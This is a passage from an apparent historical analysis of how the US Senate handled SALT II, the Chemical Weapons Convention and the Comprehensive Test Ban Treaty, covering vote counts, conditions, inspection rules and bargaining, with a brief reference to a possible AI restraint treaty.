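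Carter's advisers had meanwhile concluded that 3 percent was not enough. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, written in November, Brzezinski recommended a 5.8 percent real increase in what the Pentagon could commit to spend in fiscal 1981 and a 4.1 percent increase in what it would actually spend that year. He warned that the lowest option under discussion "would kill SALT outright". Brown told Carter much the same, but he also insisted that the country needed the money whether or not the Senate approved the treaty.

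On December 12, Carter announced that he would seek to increase defense funding by more than 5 percent for fiscal 1981 and by an average of more than 4.5 percent a year over five years. The 5 percent applied to funding that the Pentagon could commit over several years, so actual spending in 1981 would rise more slowly. Still, the offer was roughly what Nunn had asked for in July, and three months earlier Carter had been repeating an old pledge.

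After this offer, Nunn and eighteen other senators, eleven Republicans and eight Democrats in all, still had concerns and wrote to Carter about them. His reply, printed as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter 1979), shows that they had praised his new defense program but questioned parts of the treaty, the shift in the military balance and other aspects of relations with Moscow. Carter proposed early meetings and said he was confident of finding common ground. The extra defense money had gained him a hearing, but there is no evidence that it had won the senators' votes.

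Carter probably could not have won over some of the nineteen. S. I. Hayakawa of California had asked the Foreign Relations Committee to vote again on killer amendments that it had narrowly defeated. Others may have wanted to see what else Carter would offer. Their letter made bargaining easier by bringing many of the deciding votes together in one group, but it also let each senator wait for the others.

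### The request of January 3

The Senate's schedule had slipped by then. Byrd warned that a tax bill and the Armed Services Committee's wish to study five years of spending plans would probably push the debate into 1980, according to *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*. Carter hoped for a debate early in the new year and a vote in the spring, as Southerland (1980) reported in *Delay on SALT*. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in the last week of December ended that plan.

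On January 3 Carter wrote to Byrd, asking him to "delay consideration of the SALT II treaty on the Senate floor". Carter still considered the treaty in the national interest, but the White House (1980) explained that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time" for the Senate to consider it. Byrd agreed to the delay and repeated his support for the treaty.

Carter and Byrd both stressed that SALT II remained on the Senate's calendar, as Mohr (1980) reported in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*. Later accounts sometimes say incorrectly that Carter withdrew it. Democratic leaders had urged Carter to request the delay himself, so that Republicans could not claim to have forced him to pull the treaty. The delay also avoided a recorded defeat, which would have been awkward for Carter because he hoped to revive SALT II after the November election.

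The administration's position, as Molander and colleagues described it that June, was that Carter still wanted arms control on its own merits and had delayed the treaty because the invasion left him without enough domestic support, not to punish Moscow. Baker was unimpressed by the distinction and said that the administration, after refusing for so long to tie the treaty to Soviet behavior, had now done so "in a lavish way".

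### Whether the treaty was already lost

Many people in Washington thought the invasion of Afghanistan had merely given Carter a dignified way to avoid losing the vote. Ronald Reagan, then running for president, said so. Croker wrote in 1980 that the treaty had lacked the votes even before the invasion, and his judgment deserves some weight because he wanted the Senate to approve it. Rowny later recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that supporters had about 55 votes and that SALT II had been "dead in the water for several months". Mohr reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by the New York Times, had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

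Others thought the treaty could still have passed. In December FAS predicted that the Senate would probably approve it with slight changes after a standoff. By its account, the administration had the majority it needed to defeat amendments, but not yet the two-thirds it needed to approve the treaty. Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, said Carter had acted because Soviet conduct would lead enough senators to reject the treaty "at this time". Brzezinski said a year later that the Senate would probably have approved it if the two governments had finished negotiating eight to twelve months earlier, though that would make the delay as much a cause of the failure as Afghanistan.

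The two views can be reconciled. If Rowny's 55 is about right, the treaty was twelve votes short in a full Senate. The nineteen senators who had written to Carter could have supplied those twelve, unless the 55 already included several of them. Carter had just increased his offer, and the meetings he proposed had barely begun, if at all. SALT II would probably have lost a December vote, but nobody was proposing one. No one can know whether Carter could have persuaded enough of the nineteen by spring, and after the invasion few people thought he could.

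### How much the outside crises mattered

Public support for SALT II was falling before most of the crises began. NBC and Associated Press polls that Platt collected show how quickly it fell in 1979:

| | Favored the treaty | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| April | 72 percent | 19 percent |
| July | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| September | 43 percent | 50 percent |

Most of the decline in the polls came before the Soviet brigade in Cuba appeared in the news at the end of August. The signing itself may explain part of it, because people often like arms control in general more than a specific treaty with flaws. The polls do not show how senators would have voted, but they make it hard to blame the treaty's troubles mainly on Cuba, and harder still to blame the hostage crisis, which began in November.

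The revolution in Iran had already cost the United States the posts from which the CIA monitored Soviet missile tests. Glenn told Carter that this loss especially worried him, and Brown answered that no significant violation could escape detection. The Senate Intelligence Committee's generally favorable findings reassured many senators, but Glenn still opposed the treaty. The administration had handled him badly. In November 1977 he had asked for a simple table showing how well the United States could verify the limits on each weapon. He did not receive one until the following June, and it came from a middle-level official without the president's endorsement.

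Platt puts much of the blame on mistakes like this one. He says Carter's team left the politics to technical experts and undersold the treaty, and that senior officials began defending it in public too late. He thinks the Senate might have consented to the treaty largely unchanged if the administration had handled it better. The evidence for that is mixed. Carter's team had shown it could win a close Senate vote in 1978, when the Panama Canal treaties got two-thirds with one vote to spare. But that fight had used up goodwill. Byrd faced angry mail from West Virginia over both Panama and SALT, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

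The crises probably hurt the treaty mainly by delaying it. The brigade took up the administration's attention in September, when it was trying to settle the defense budget with Nunn. The hostage crisis dominated the news from early November, a few days before the committee's vote, and made Carter look weaker, though senators learned nothing new from it about Soviet compliance. Each delay left more time for another event to hurt the treaty. Afghanistan was different because the Soviet Union invaded it while the Senate was deciding whether to make an agreement with the Soviets. By early January there was widespread agreement that an early vote would fail.

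### What became of the defense spending

Carter kept the defense increase after he shelved the treaty. The budget he sent to Congress in January 1980 proposed real growth of 5.4 percent. Inflation soon reduced the budget's real value, and by spring his officials were promising only "at least 3 percent". The Association of the United States Army complained in *The Proposed Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) that even the January request was too small, since public opinion would now support more. Congress and then President Reagan increased defense spending much faster than Carter had planned.

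The MX survived too, although Reagan abandoned the plan for its shelters in 1981 and the Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos. The senators who had asked for a stronger defense therefore got most of what they wanted without voting for SALT II. Carter had offered the money and the missile before the Senate was ready to vote, and neither depended on the result. He probably could not have made them conditional, because his defense secretary was arguing that the country needed the spending in any case, and a threat to cancel it would have confirmed the critics' suspicions about him.

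In June 1980 Carter's advisers were considering a "crash effort" to win the Senate's consent by the spring of 1981. Molander and colleagues expected that any new attempt would increase the pressure on the administration to commit to further defense spending. Edmund Muskie, who had left the Senate to become secretary of state, doubted that the votes could be found. Reagan's victory in November ended the discussion.

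Reagan had opposed SALT II as a candidate, but as president he observed its main limits as a political commitment. The Soviet Union mostly did the same, although it never dismantled the weapons the treaty would have required it to give up. In 1986, after accusing Moscow of violations, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, and American forces exceeded them that November.

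The following year the Senate voted 55 to 44 to keep alive a proposal that would have forced Reagan to return to some of the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987). Supporters needed only a simple majority to attach the proposal to a defense bill, whereas approving the treaty would have taken two-thirds of the senators voting, eleven more than they had.

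## The Chemical Weapons Convention, approved in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its members must destroy any they have, along with the plants that made them, and must let international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate consented to it on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, although Republicans held 55 seats and Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was determined to stop it. An AI restraint treaty might also send inspectors into private companies, and the convention is the closest precedent for that among the arms control treaties the Senate has debated.

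The United States gave up few weapons by joining. In 1985, as Tucker points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush said the country would renounce chemical weapons even for retaliation once the convention took effect, and his administration signed it in January 1993. Senators therefore argued mostly about whether other countries would cheat and what inspections would cost American companies.

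### How the inspections work

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, conducts the inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* calls the system the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty, because it covers civilian as well as government facilities.

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other agents with few uses except as weapons. Schedule 2 contains mostly ingredients for such agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk but can also kill, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Governments declare the plants that handle these chemicals. In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared plant and checks whether its activities match the declaration.

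A country with a secret weapons program is unlikely to declare its weapons plants, so the convention also provides for challenge inspections. Any member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect a site in that country, declared or not, at short notice. The Reagan administration had proposed such inspections in 1984, in a version that gave governments no right to refuse.

### The abandoned vote of September 1996

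President Bill Clinton could have sought a vote in 1993 or 1994, while Democrats still controlled the Senate. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, fault him for not doing so. All three had worked in support of the convention, so their account of its opponents is not neutral, but they are also hard on its supporters.

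After Republicans won the Senate in 1994, Helms held the convention in the Foreign Relations Committee, which he chaired. Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, got Helms to release it in December 1995 while bargaining with him over a State Department bill. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, then led a bipartisan group that replaced Helms's draft resolution with one the committee approved 13 to 5. The committee recommended consent with seven conditions and eleven other provisions, according to its *Senate Executive Report 104-33*.

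The Senate agreed to vote on the convention by September 14, 1996, about seven weeks before the presidential election. In the week before the deadline, former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger presented a letter in which more than fifty former officials opposed the convention. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, warned his former colleagues against "illusory arms control measures". Helms and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, said they had the votes to defeat it. Clinton had done little to win votes for the convention, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the majority leader, Trent Lott, to withdraw it from consideration.

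When a new Congress met in January 1997, the convention went back to Helms's committee and Lugar's resolution lapsed. But Hungary had meanwhile become the sixty-fifth country to ratify, so the convention would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States. Krepon judged that the deadline helped both sides. As it approached, opponents found delay harder to defend, but Clinton also became more willing to make a deal.

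### What Helms and Lott wanted for a floor vote

Lott and Helms made demands that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. In January, Lott made his first, that Clinton seek the Senate's consent to changes in two existing agreements, the ABM Treaty and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Helms wanted a reorganization of the State Department, reform of the United Nations and a bill on national missile defense.

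Lott also chose nine Republicans, most of them opposed to the treaty or skeptical of it, to negotiate conditions with the White House, and left Lugar out. By mid-March everyone in the group except Helms had accepted 17 conditions. Helms had said that without his changes the treaty "will not leave my committee", and by then he was bargaining separately with Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat. The two had agreed on 23 conditions by mid-April. Democrats threatened several times to halt the Senate's other business unless Lott set a date.

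The deal came together on April 17. Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, announced that the Senate would vote on the convention by April 24. Clinton approved a plan to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US Information Agency, and parts of the Agency for International Development into the State Department. John Holum, who ran the arms control agency, had already summed up the offer: "I'll let you have the golden egg if you'll let me kill the goose." The plan was more drastic than a Helms bill that Clinton had vetoed a year earlier.

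The administration had also promised Lott the two treaty submissions, and it now gave Helms's committee a say over any plan to repay American debts to the United Nations. Clinton denied that any of this was a trade, but his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters that he would not believe the denial either if he were in their place.

On the same day, the Senate voted 53 to 44 to pass Kyl's bill against chemical and biological weapons. Its bans applied only inside the United States, and Lugar objected that it would not eliminate a single weapon abroad. The bill was politically useful because opponents of the convention could cite it as a vote against poison gas, and supporters could vote for it to placate the Republican leaders before voting for the convention.

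Helms still voted against the convention a week later, but the reorganization had persuaded him to release it from committee. Clinton had made this concession to a committed opponent so that other senators could vote, whereas Carter had used defense increases in 1979 to try to win over undecided senators.

### The case against the convention, and the conditions that answered it

Opponents mainly argued that the convention would not stop cheating. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation called it unverifiable and unenforceable in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring 1996). Critics also expected Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea to stay out. Former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Helms's committee that he would have supported a verifiable, global ban that disarmed the countries most likely to use the weapons, according to statements collected by the Acronym Institute.

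Supporters replied that membership would let the United States demand an inspection wherever it suspected a violation. *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the prospect of an inspection would deter cheating. This was a fair answer about members, but it did not address countries that refused to join. In its final resolution, the U.S. Senate (1997) partly conceded the critics' point by referring to the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. The best reply is probably that, without the convention, those agencies would have had to watch the same countries with fewer means of checking.

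Several of the 28 conditions addressed this fear. If the president finds persuasive evidence of a serious violation, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection. If the violation lasts more than a year, he must ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership. Another condition required the Pentagon to improve the equipment and training of American forces for defense against chemical attack, much as the 1963 safeguards were promises of military programs to offset the test ban. It also required the Army to keep a general in charge of its chemical school.

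Critics also claimed that the convention would spread chemical weapons. Article X offers members help defending themselves against chemical attack, and Article XI encourages peaceful trade in chemicals. Rumsfeld, Weinberger and James Schlesinger, another former defense secretary, compared these articles to programs that had shared civilian nuclear technology. In response, the Senate allowed the United States to give some countries only medical antidotes and treatment under Article X. It also required Clinton to obtain assurances from each member of the Australia Group, the countries that coordinate controls on chemical exports, that those controls would continue.

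Because Article XXII of the convention forbids reservations, the Senate had to write conditions that, at least formally, left US obligations unchanged. Senators resented this and told negotiators never to accept such a clause again. They also required Clinton to inform the other member countries that the Senate still claimed the right to attach reservations. Among the narrower conditions, one preserved the military's freedom to use tear gas in some peacekeeping operations, and another capped the annual US contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, adjusted for inflation. Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, negotiated a third on safer ways to destroy the American stockpile.

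Opponents had argued that foreign inspectors would search private property without a warrant, in violation of the Fourth Amendment. In response, one of the two conditions that changed how inspectors could work in the United States required the government to get a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. This condition was among the last to be settled. An administrative warrant was enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection required a criminal warrant based on probable cause, which might be hard to show if the accusing country had offered only weak evidence. The Constitution might have required much of this anyway, so it is hard to tell how much verification the Senate gave up.

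The other, more damaging condition required Clinton to certify, before ratifying, that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors can test samples at the plant, but if the result is ambiguous or the host disputes it, testing at an independent laboratory elsewhere may be the best way to settle it. Krepon and colleagues warned that China, Russia and Iran would probably copy the restriction, and noted that the convention already had ample protections for confidential material in samples.

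Krepon and Smithson disagree about where the restriction came from. Krepon attributes it more to a pre-emptive concession by Clinton's National Security Council staff than to Republican insistence. Smithson reports that Senate staff insisted on it to protect trade and security secrets, and that White House staff accepted it because they thought inspectors could use an American mobile laboratory. In both accounts, the White House seems to have underestimated what it was giving up.

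### The chemical industry's support

Opponents expected inspections to be a heavy burden on business. The former officials who signed Weinberger's letter had warned of a huge new bureaucracy and costly inspections. In the week before the vote, Helms gave Republican senators reams of paper that he said companies would have to fill out.

But the companies that handled most of the chemicals supported the convention. Their main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had helped shape and test the inspections, and it led a coalition that included makers of drugs and pesticides. Its lobbyists told senators that the inspections would not expose trade secrets, and responded to Helms's stack of paper by showing them the short forms that the industry had helped design. *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship* calls the industry's cooperation with governments on the convention unprecedented.

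The companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. American producers depended heavily on exports, so staying out would have cost them sales. Some of the penalties would begin only in 2000, but they would apply automatically, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. Joining meant paperwork and inspections that the industry had already tried. An industry that had not helped design the inspections, or that stood to lose nothing by staying out, might have found that burden less acceptable.

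Critics then turned to small businesses. They cited the National Federation of Independent Business, which had expressed "serious concern" in 1996 about possible regulation. By early 1997 the federation said it did not oppose the convention or expect it to affect its members. Smithson, who was visiting Senate offices at the time, thinks the industry's lobbying kept the critics from frightening more senators into voting no. But the lobbying did not persuade Helms to release the convention.

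### The last two days

All 45 Democrats ended up voting for the convention, so Clinton needed 22 Republicans. A White House count shortly before the debate found only eight firmly in favor. The deciding votes lay with 33 others, of whom 11 were leaning toward the convention, 10 were leaning against it and 12 were undecided. Several Republicans told Clinton they were waiting to see what Lott would do.

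Dole spoke first, appearing at the White House on April 23 as the debate was starting. He said he would now vote for the convention if he were still in the Senate, because the 28 conditions had dealt with his main concerns. Helms said the conditions only added "sweetener to hemlock". They had not changed the treaty's text, but they gave Dole a respectable reason to change his mind, and undecided Republicans could cite the same reason.

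Clinton then wrote to Lott, promising that if other countries used Articles X and XI as a pretext to violate the convention's bans, he would consult Congress and be prepared to withdraw. The convention already allowed members to withdraw, so Clinton conceded little. Lott called the promise an "ironclad commitment" and announced on April 24 that he would vote yes, since the country was "marginally better off" with the convention than without it.

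Before approving the treaty, the Senate voted on five "killer" conditions. One would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify, and another would have made it wait for a group of countries that included Iran, Iraq, North Korea and China. A third would have deleted Articles X and XI. The conditions were dangerous to the treaty because each needed only a simple majority, and there were 55 Republicans in the Senate. Lott supported all five. The Senate rejected them all, but on the closest votes supporters were only seven short of a majority.

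The Senate approved the convention itself late that evening with seven votes to spare. Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor, and every member of their Senate leadership except Lott voted no. In *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, Parachini (1997) took the result as proof that the parties could still cooperate. Krepon thought it was a bad sign for later treaties that so narrow a majority of Republicans had supported one that Reagan and Bush had negotiated.

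It is hard to know how many votes Lott brought with him, but Smithson doubts that it was many, since several senators said he had not lobbied them. She gives more credit to Lugar, John McCain of Arizona, and the retired commanders who endorsed the convention. Lugar had mastered the details and had been sending colleagues rebuttals of the critics for months. Public opinion seems to have mattered less. One poll found 84 percent in favor, yet 26 senators voted no. Connie Mack of Florida was among them, even though supporters had sent him thirteen favorable editorials from newspapers in his state.

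### The exemptions of 1998

The next day, Clinton promised to carry out all 28 conditions (*Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). But Congress still had to pass a law before the government could make private companies report their chemicals or admit inspectors. Passing the law took eighteen months, and the Senate Judiciary Committee added exemptions to the bill. Supporters hoped to revise the exemptions when the House and Senate reconciled their versions (Congressional Research Service, 2002), but Congress put the bill unchanged into a huge spending package, which Clinton signed in October 1998.

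The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* limits inspections in three main ways:

- the president may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security;
- no sample may leave the United States for analysis, which put the Senate's condition into a statute;
- companies need not report, or accept routine inspections for, mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

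The act also protects companies in ways that interfere less with verification. An owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then seek a warrant. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join it, so a company need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution case. A company that loses trade secrets can sue the United States.

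OPCW officials were especially worried about the president's power to refuse inspections and the ban on sending samples abroad, both of which the Arms Control Association said violated the convention. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) reported concern that these provisions would hurt American credibility. If other countries copied them, American inspectors would find it harder to confirm suspicions about a foreign plant.

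The threshold for mixtures always applies, and it exempts some plants from routine inspection altogether. The president's power to refuse an inspection matters only if another country demands a challenge inspection, and no member requested one in the convention's first twenty-five years. This power has probably done harm mainly by weakening the American position abroad. The Senate had ordered the president to seek challenge inspections urgently when he found evidence of cheating, and Congress then allowed him to refuse them at home.

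### Consent at the cost of weaker verification

Weaker verification helped the convention win Senate approval, but some of the concessions were probably unnecessary. The industry with the most secrets to protect had accepted the inspections as negotiated. If Krepon is right, Clinton's staff conceded the ban on exporting samples before Republicans had insisted on it. The warrant requirement is easier to justify, because it answered a constitutional objection that wavering senators could take seriously.

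The power to refuse inspections became law long after the Senate had voted, so it cannot have been a condition of consent. Yet Lott counted the implementing bill among his gains, saying in June 1997 that Republicans had "fixed some additional problems" through it. The agreement of April 17 had committed the Senate to take up that bill within weeks of approving the convention. Opponents who lost the vote on the treaty therefore had another chance to limit inspections, through ordinary legislation. By then the United States had already joined, and Clinton no longer had a deadline to use against them.

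## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, rejected in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. The Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one "present". Only four Republicans supported it, although 29 had voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention two and a half years earlier. It was the first major treaty the Senate had voted down since the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*.

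President Clinton signed the test ban in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the treaty would have made its existing moratorium permanent. It provided for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and, once in force, for inspections of suspicious sites. But it can take effect only when all 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and only 26 had done so by the time of the Senate vote.

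### Two years without a hearing

Jesse Helms blocked the treaty in the Foreign Relations Committee, as he had the Chemical Weapons Convention. In January 1998 he told Clinton that he would not hold hearings on it until the president submitted two other agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on global warming and changes to the ABM Treaty. Clinton had promised Trent Lott in 1997 that he would submit the ABM changes, but he was waiting for the Russian parliament to approve START II first, and it had still not done so when the Senate voted on the test ban. Clinton showed no intention of submitting Kyoto.

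The White House did little to break the deadlock. Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups lobbying for the treaty, writes in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that Clinton's national security team was preoccupied in 1998 with expanding NATO. The president's impeachment trial and the war over Kosovo then took up much of the first half of 1999. Clinton had appointed a coordinator to win Senate votes for NATO expansion, but he never appointed one for the test ban.

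On July 20 all 45 Senate Democrats signed a letter asking for hearings and a chance to consider the treaty before an international conference on it that autumn. Helms replied by inviting Byron Dorgan, the North Dakota Democrat who led their campaign for the treaty, to help him get Clinton to submit the ABM and Kyoto agreements to the Senate. In September Dorgan threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until Lott scheduled the treaty.

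### The opponents count to 44

Republican opponents had been preparing since the spring. Jon Kyl learned of the conference in April and expected Clinton to use it to campaign for the treaty, according to *The Right Thing for Our Country*, a sympathetic Washington Examiner account based partly on talks with Republican senators and their staffs. In May, Kyl and Paul Coverdell of Georgia met Lott and Helms, who both supported killing the treaty or keeping it in committee.

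By June, Kyl and Coverdell had found as many as 30 Republicans already opposed. They had also asked the 17 Republicans up for re-election in 2000, and all but James Jeffords of Vermont said they would be happy to see the Senate defeat the treaty in 1999, before it could become an issue in their campaigns.

Kyl and Coverdell kept their vote count quiet and avoided colleagues who might reveal it. Over the August recess they compiled briefing books, and in September they brought in retired weapons scientists to answer questions. By mid-September they had 34 votes, enough to block the treaty. Lott and Helms wanted at least 40 before risking a vote, because Helms remembered that some Republicans had given way to the White House in 1997. By the end of September the two senators had 44 firm commitments, or 42 by another account.

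If all 44 Republicans voted no, the treaty could not pass. The other 11 Republicans and all 45 Democrats would have made 56 votes, 11 short of two-thirds.

James Schlesinger was the opponents' most effective witness. He had run the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which used to build the country's nuclear weapons, so he could speak about both the warheads and the intelligence needed to catch cheating. At a lunch for Republican senators on September 21, he explained what he saw as the treaty's flaws, and some of those present thought the lunch was the turning point. When Susan Collins, a moderate from Maine, wavered, he met with her alone for half an hour, and she stayed opposed. Lott later said that Schlesinger "had the greatest impact on me".

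### The agreement of October 1

The Democrats did not know about the count. On September 22 their leaders met Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, and agreed to propose a nonbinding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000. They thought Lott was unlikely to call a quick vote instead. A week later, when the Republicans learned of the resolution, Lott offered to hold the vote on October 7 after ten hours of debate.

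Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, bargained for more time, and on October 1 the Senate adopted a unanimous-consent agreement. Such agreements set the terms of a debate and can be adopted or changed only if no senator objects. This one allowed 14 hours of debate and a vote as early as October 12, according to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999). The Armed Services Committee would hold three hearings. The Senate could consider only two amendments and would vote without a report from the Foreign Relations Committee.

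Democrats had several reasons to accept these terms. They had demanded a vote so loudly that refusing one would have looked foolish, and they feared the treaty would otherwise wait until at least the middle of 2001. Some also thought they could use the treaty's defeat in the 2000 campaign. Daschle expected to find "open-minded Republicans willing to work with us" on revisions, as they had in 1997. But White House staff reportedly doubted they could negotiate seriously in two weeks and advised him to turn the offer down.

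The staff were right about the time. The conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention had taken weeks to negotiate, and in 1999 nobody negotiated conditions on the test ban treaty. Helms had reason to prefer this, because the earlier conditions had helped pass a treaty he opposed.

### What counts as an explosion, and who could detect one

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The United States reads this as a ban on any experiment with a nuclear yield, meaning one that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction. This still allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives on nuclear material without starting such a reaction.

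Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, objected that other countries might not share the American reading of the ban. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) maintains that all five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban the same way. But a common understanding is worth less if a government can secretly violate the ban.

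Few people doubted that the United States would detect a large nuclear test, but detecting small ones was less certain, especially in 1999, when the treaty's organization had not yet certified any monitoring stations. Cohen recalls in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that it was unclear then whether the network could detect explosions below one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT. A country could also muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground chamber instead of packing it tightly into rock. The chamber weakens the shock wave that reaches distant sensors, so a large explosion looks like a small one. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who supported the treaty, conceded in the Congressional Record (1999) that monitors might miss such tests.

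Senators disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Robinson, who directed Sandia, one of the three national weapons laboratories, testified that tests below a kiloton could be useful for some kinds of weapons and that monitors would probably never be able to identify all such tests. He warned that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed the ban strictly while others tested up to the limit of detection.

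Kimball answered that a country cannot properly assess a hydrogen bomb using tests with yields below a few hundred tons. In his view, monitoring only had to make militarily useful cheating too risky. This was a good argument about the balance between the large nuclear powers, which most senators worried about. It was a weaker defense of a treaty that banned every explosion, however small, because supporters were in effect admitting that part of the treaty was unenforceable.

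### Keeping warheads reliable without tests

Opponents also doubted that the United States could trust its warheads indefinitely without testing them. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which found that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to fix problems. They said that in three-quarters of those cases, only testing had revealed the problem.

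Kimball cited a later study by all three laboratories, which covered about 830 defects found in American weapons between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of them. Technicians had found the rest mainly by taking weapons apart and inspecting them. Of 387 tests since 1970, only one had detected a flaw caused by aging.

The two studies conflict less than the debate suggested, because the first counted designs, many of which had faults from the start, while the second counted individual defects. Together they suggest that testing matters much more for introducing new warheads than for maintaining old ones. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Foreign Relations Committee that warheads rebuilt to their original specifications would be as good as new. His answer did not satisfy senators who thought the United States might someday need new designs.

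In place of testing, the government used stockpile stewardship, a $4.5 billion-a-year program of inspections, computer simulations, and laser and subcritical experiments. Clinton had set the policy for it in a 1993 directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Each year the secretaries of defense and energy had to certify to the president that the stockpile was safe and reliable.

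The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories had endorsed the treaty in February 1998, but they sounded less certain when they testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on October 7, 1999, six days before the vote. They said the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which was meant to maintain the arsenal without nuclear tests, would not be complete until the middle of the next decade, and that they could not guarantee before then that it would work. Bruce Tarter of Livermore called it "an excellent bet" but "not a sure thing". The next day the directors wrote that they remained confident a fully funded program could maintain the deterrent, but opponents were already quoting the testimony on the Senate floor.

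The directors may not have changed their minds. Scientists seldom offer guarantees, and Kimball suspects that the laboratories stressed the program's difficulties partly to protect its funding. If he is right, the directors had a reason to say the treaty was not yet safe, because they wanted to keep the funding that was meant to make it so. Senators had relied on the Joint Chiefs for a similar judgment in 1963. In 1999 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and four of his predecessors supported the treaty, but six former defense secretaries signed a letter against it, so a hesitant senator could find expert support for either vote.

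### Why six safeguards won so few votes

Clinton had attached six safeguards to the treaty, modeled on the four from 1963. The first five committed the United States to the stewardship program, modern laboratories, a continuing ability to resume testing, and better monitoring and intelligence. Under the sixth, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to the deterrent.

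Clinton's offer was less like Kennedy's in 1963 than it seemed. Both presidents offered money to the laboratories and their allies in the Senate, but Kennedy also offered underground tests, while Clinton offered the money in place of tests.

Senators also did not have to vote for the treaty to get money for stewardship. Congress was already funding the program because the country had stopped testing, and it would presumably continue to do so if the treaty failed. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whose state had two of the three laboratories, voted against the treaty. He could be sure the funding would continue because he chaired the subcommittee that provided it.

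Reid, the senior Democrat on the same subcommittee, had a stronger local reason to oppose the treaty, but he voted for it. The Nevada Test Site had employed more than 11,000 people at the height of testing, and only a little over 2,000 were left. If jobs and budgets at home had decided their votes, each man might well have voted the other way.

Perhaps the safeguards would have won more votes if Republicans had been able to claim credit for them, as they could for the 1997 conditions. Clinton had announced his safeguards in 1995, before the negotiations ended, and the agreement of October 1 left no time to rework them. Kyl bargained over the nuclear weapons budget in 2010, but in 1999 he was not seeking concessions in exchange for his support.

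### Richard Lugar votes no

Supporters had estimated in September that they needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 senators they considered undecided. They were counting on Republicans who usually favored international agreements, above all Richard Lugar, who had done much for the Chemical Weapons Convention. On October 7 Lugar announced he would vote against the test ban. Slade Gorton, a Republican from Washington, called Lugar's decision "fatal".

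Lugar had little confidence that the treaty's inspections and penalties would stop other countries from testing, and he worried about keeping American weapons safe and reliable under it. He also complained that the Senate was taking it up in an "abrupt and truncated manner" and said that many senators knew little about it.

Domenici, John Warner of Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska had also announced their opposition by the end of the first day of debate, October 8. They gave reluctant Republicans political cover to vote no, much as Bob Dole had given them cover to vote yes in 1997.

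### How the postponement failed

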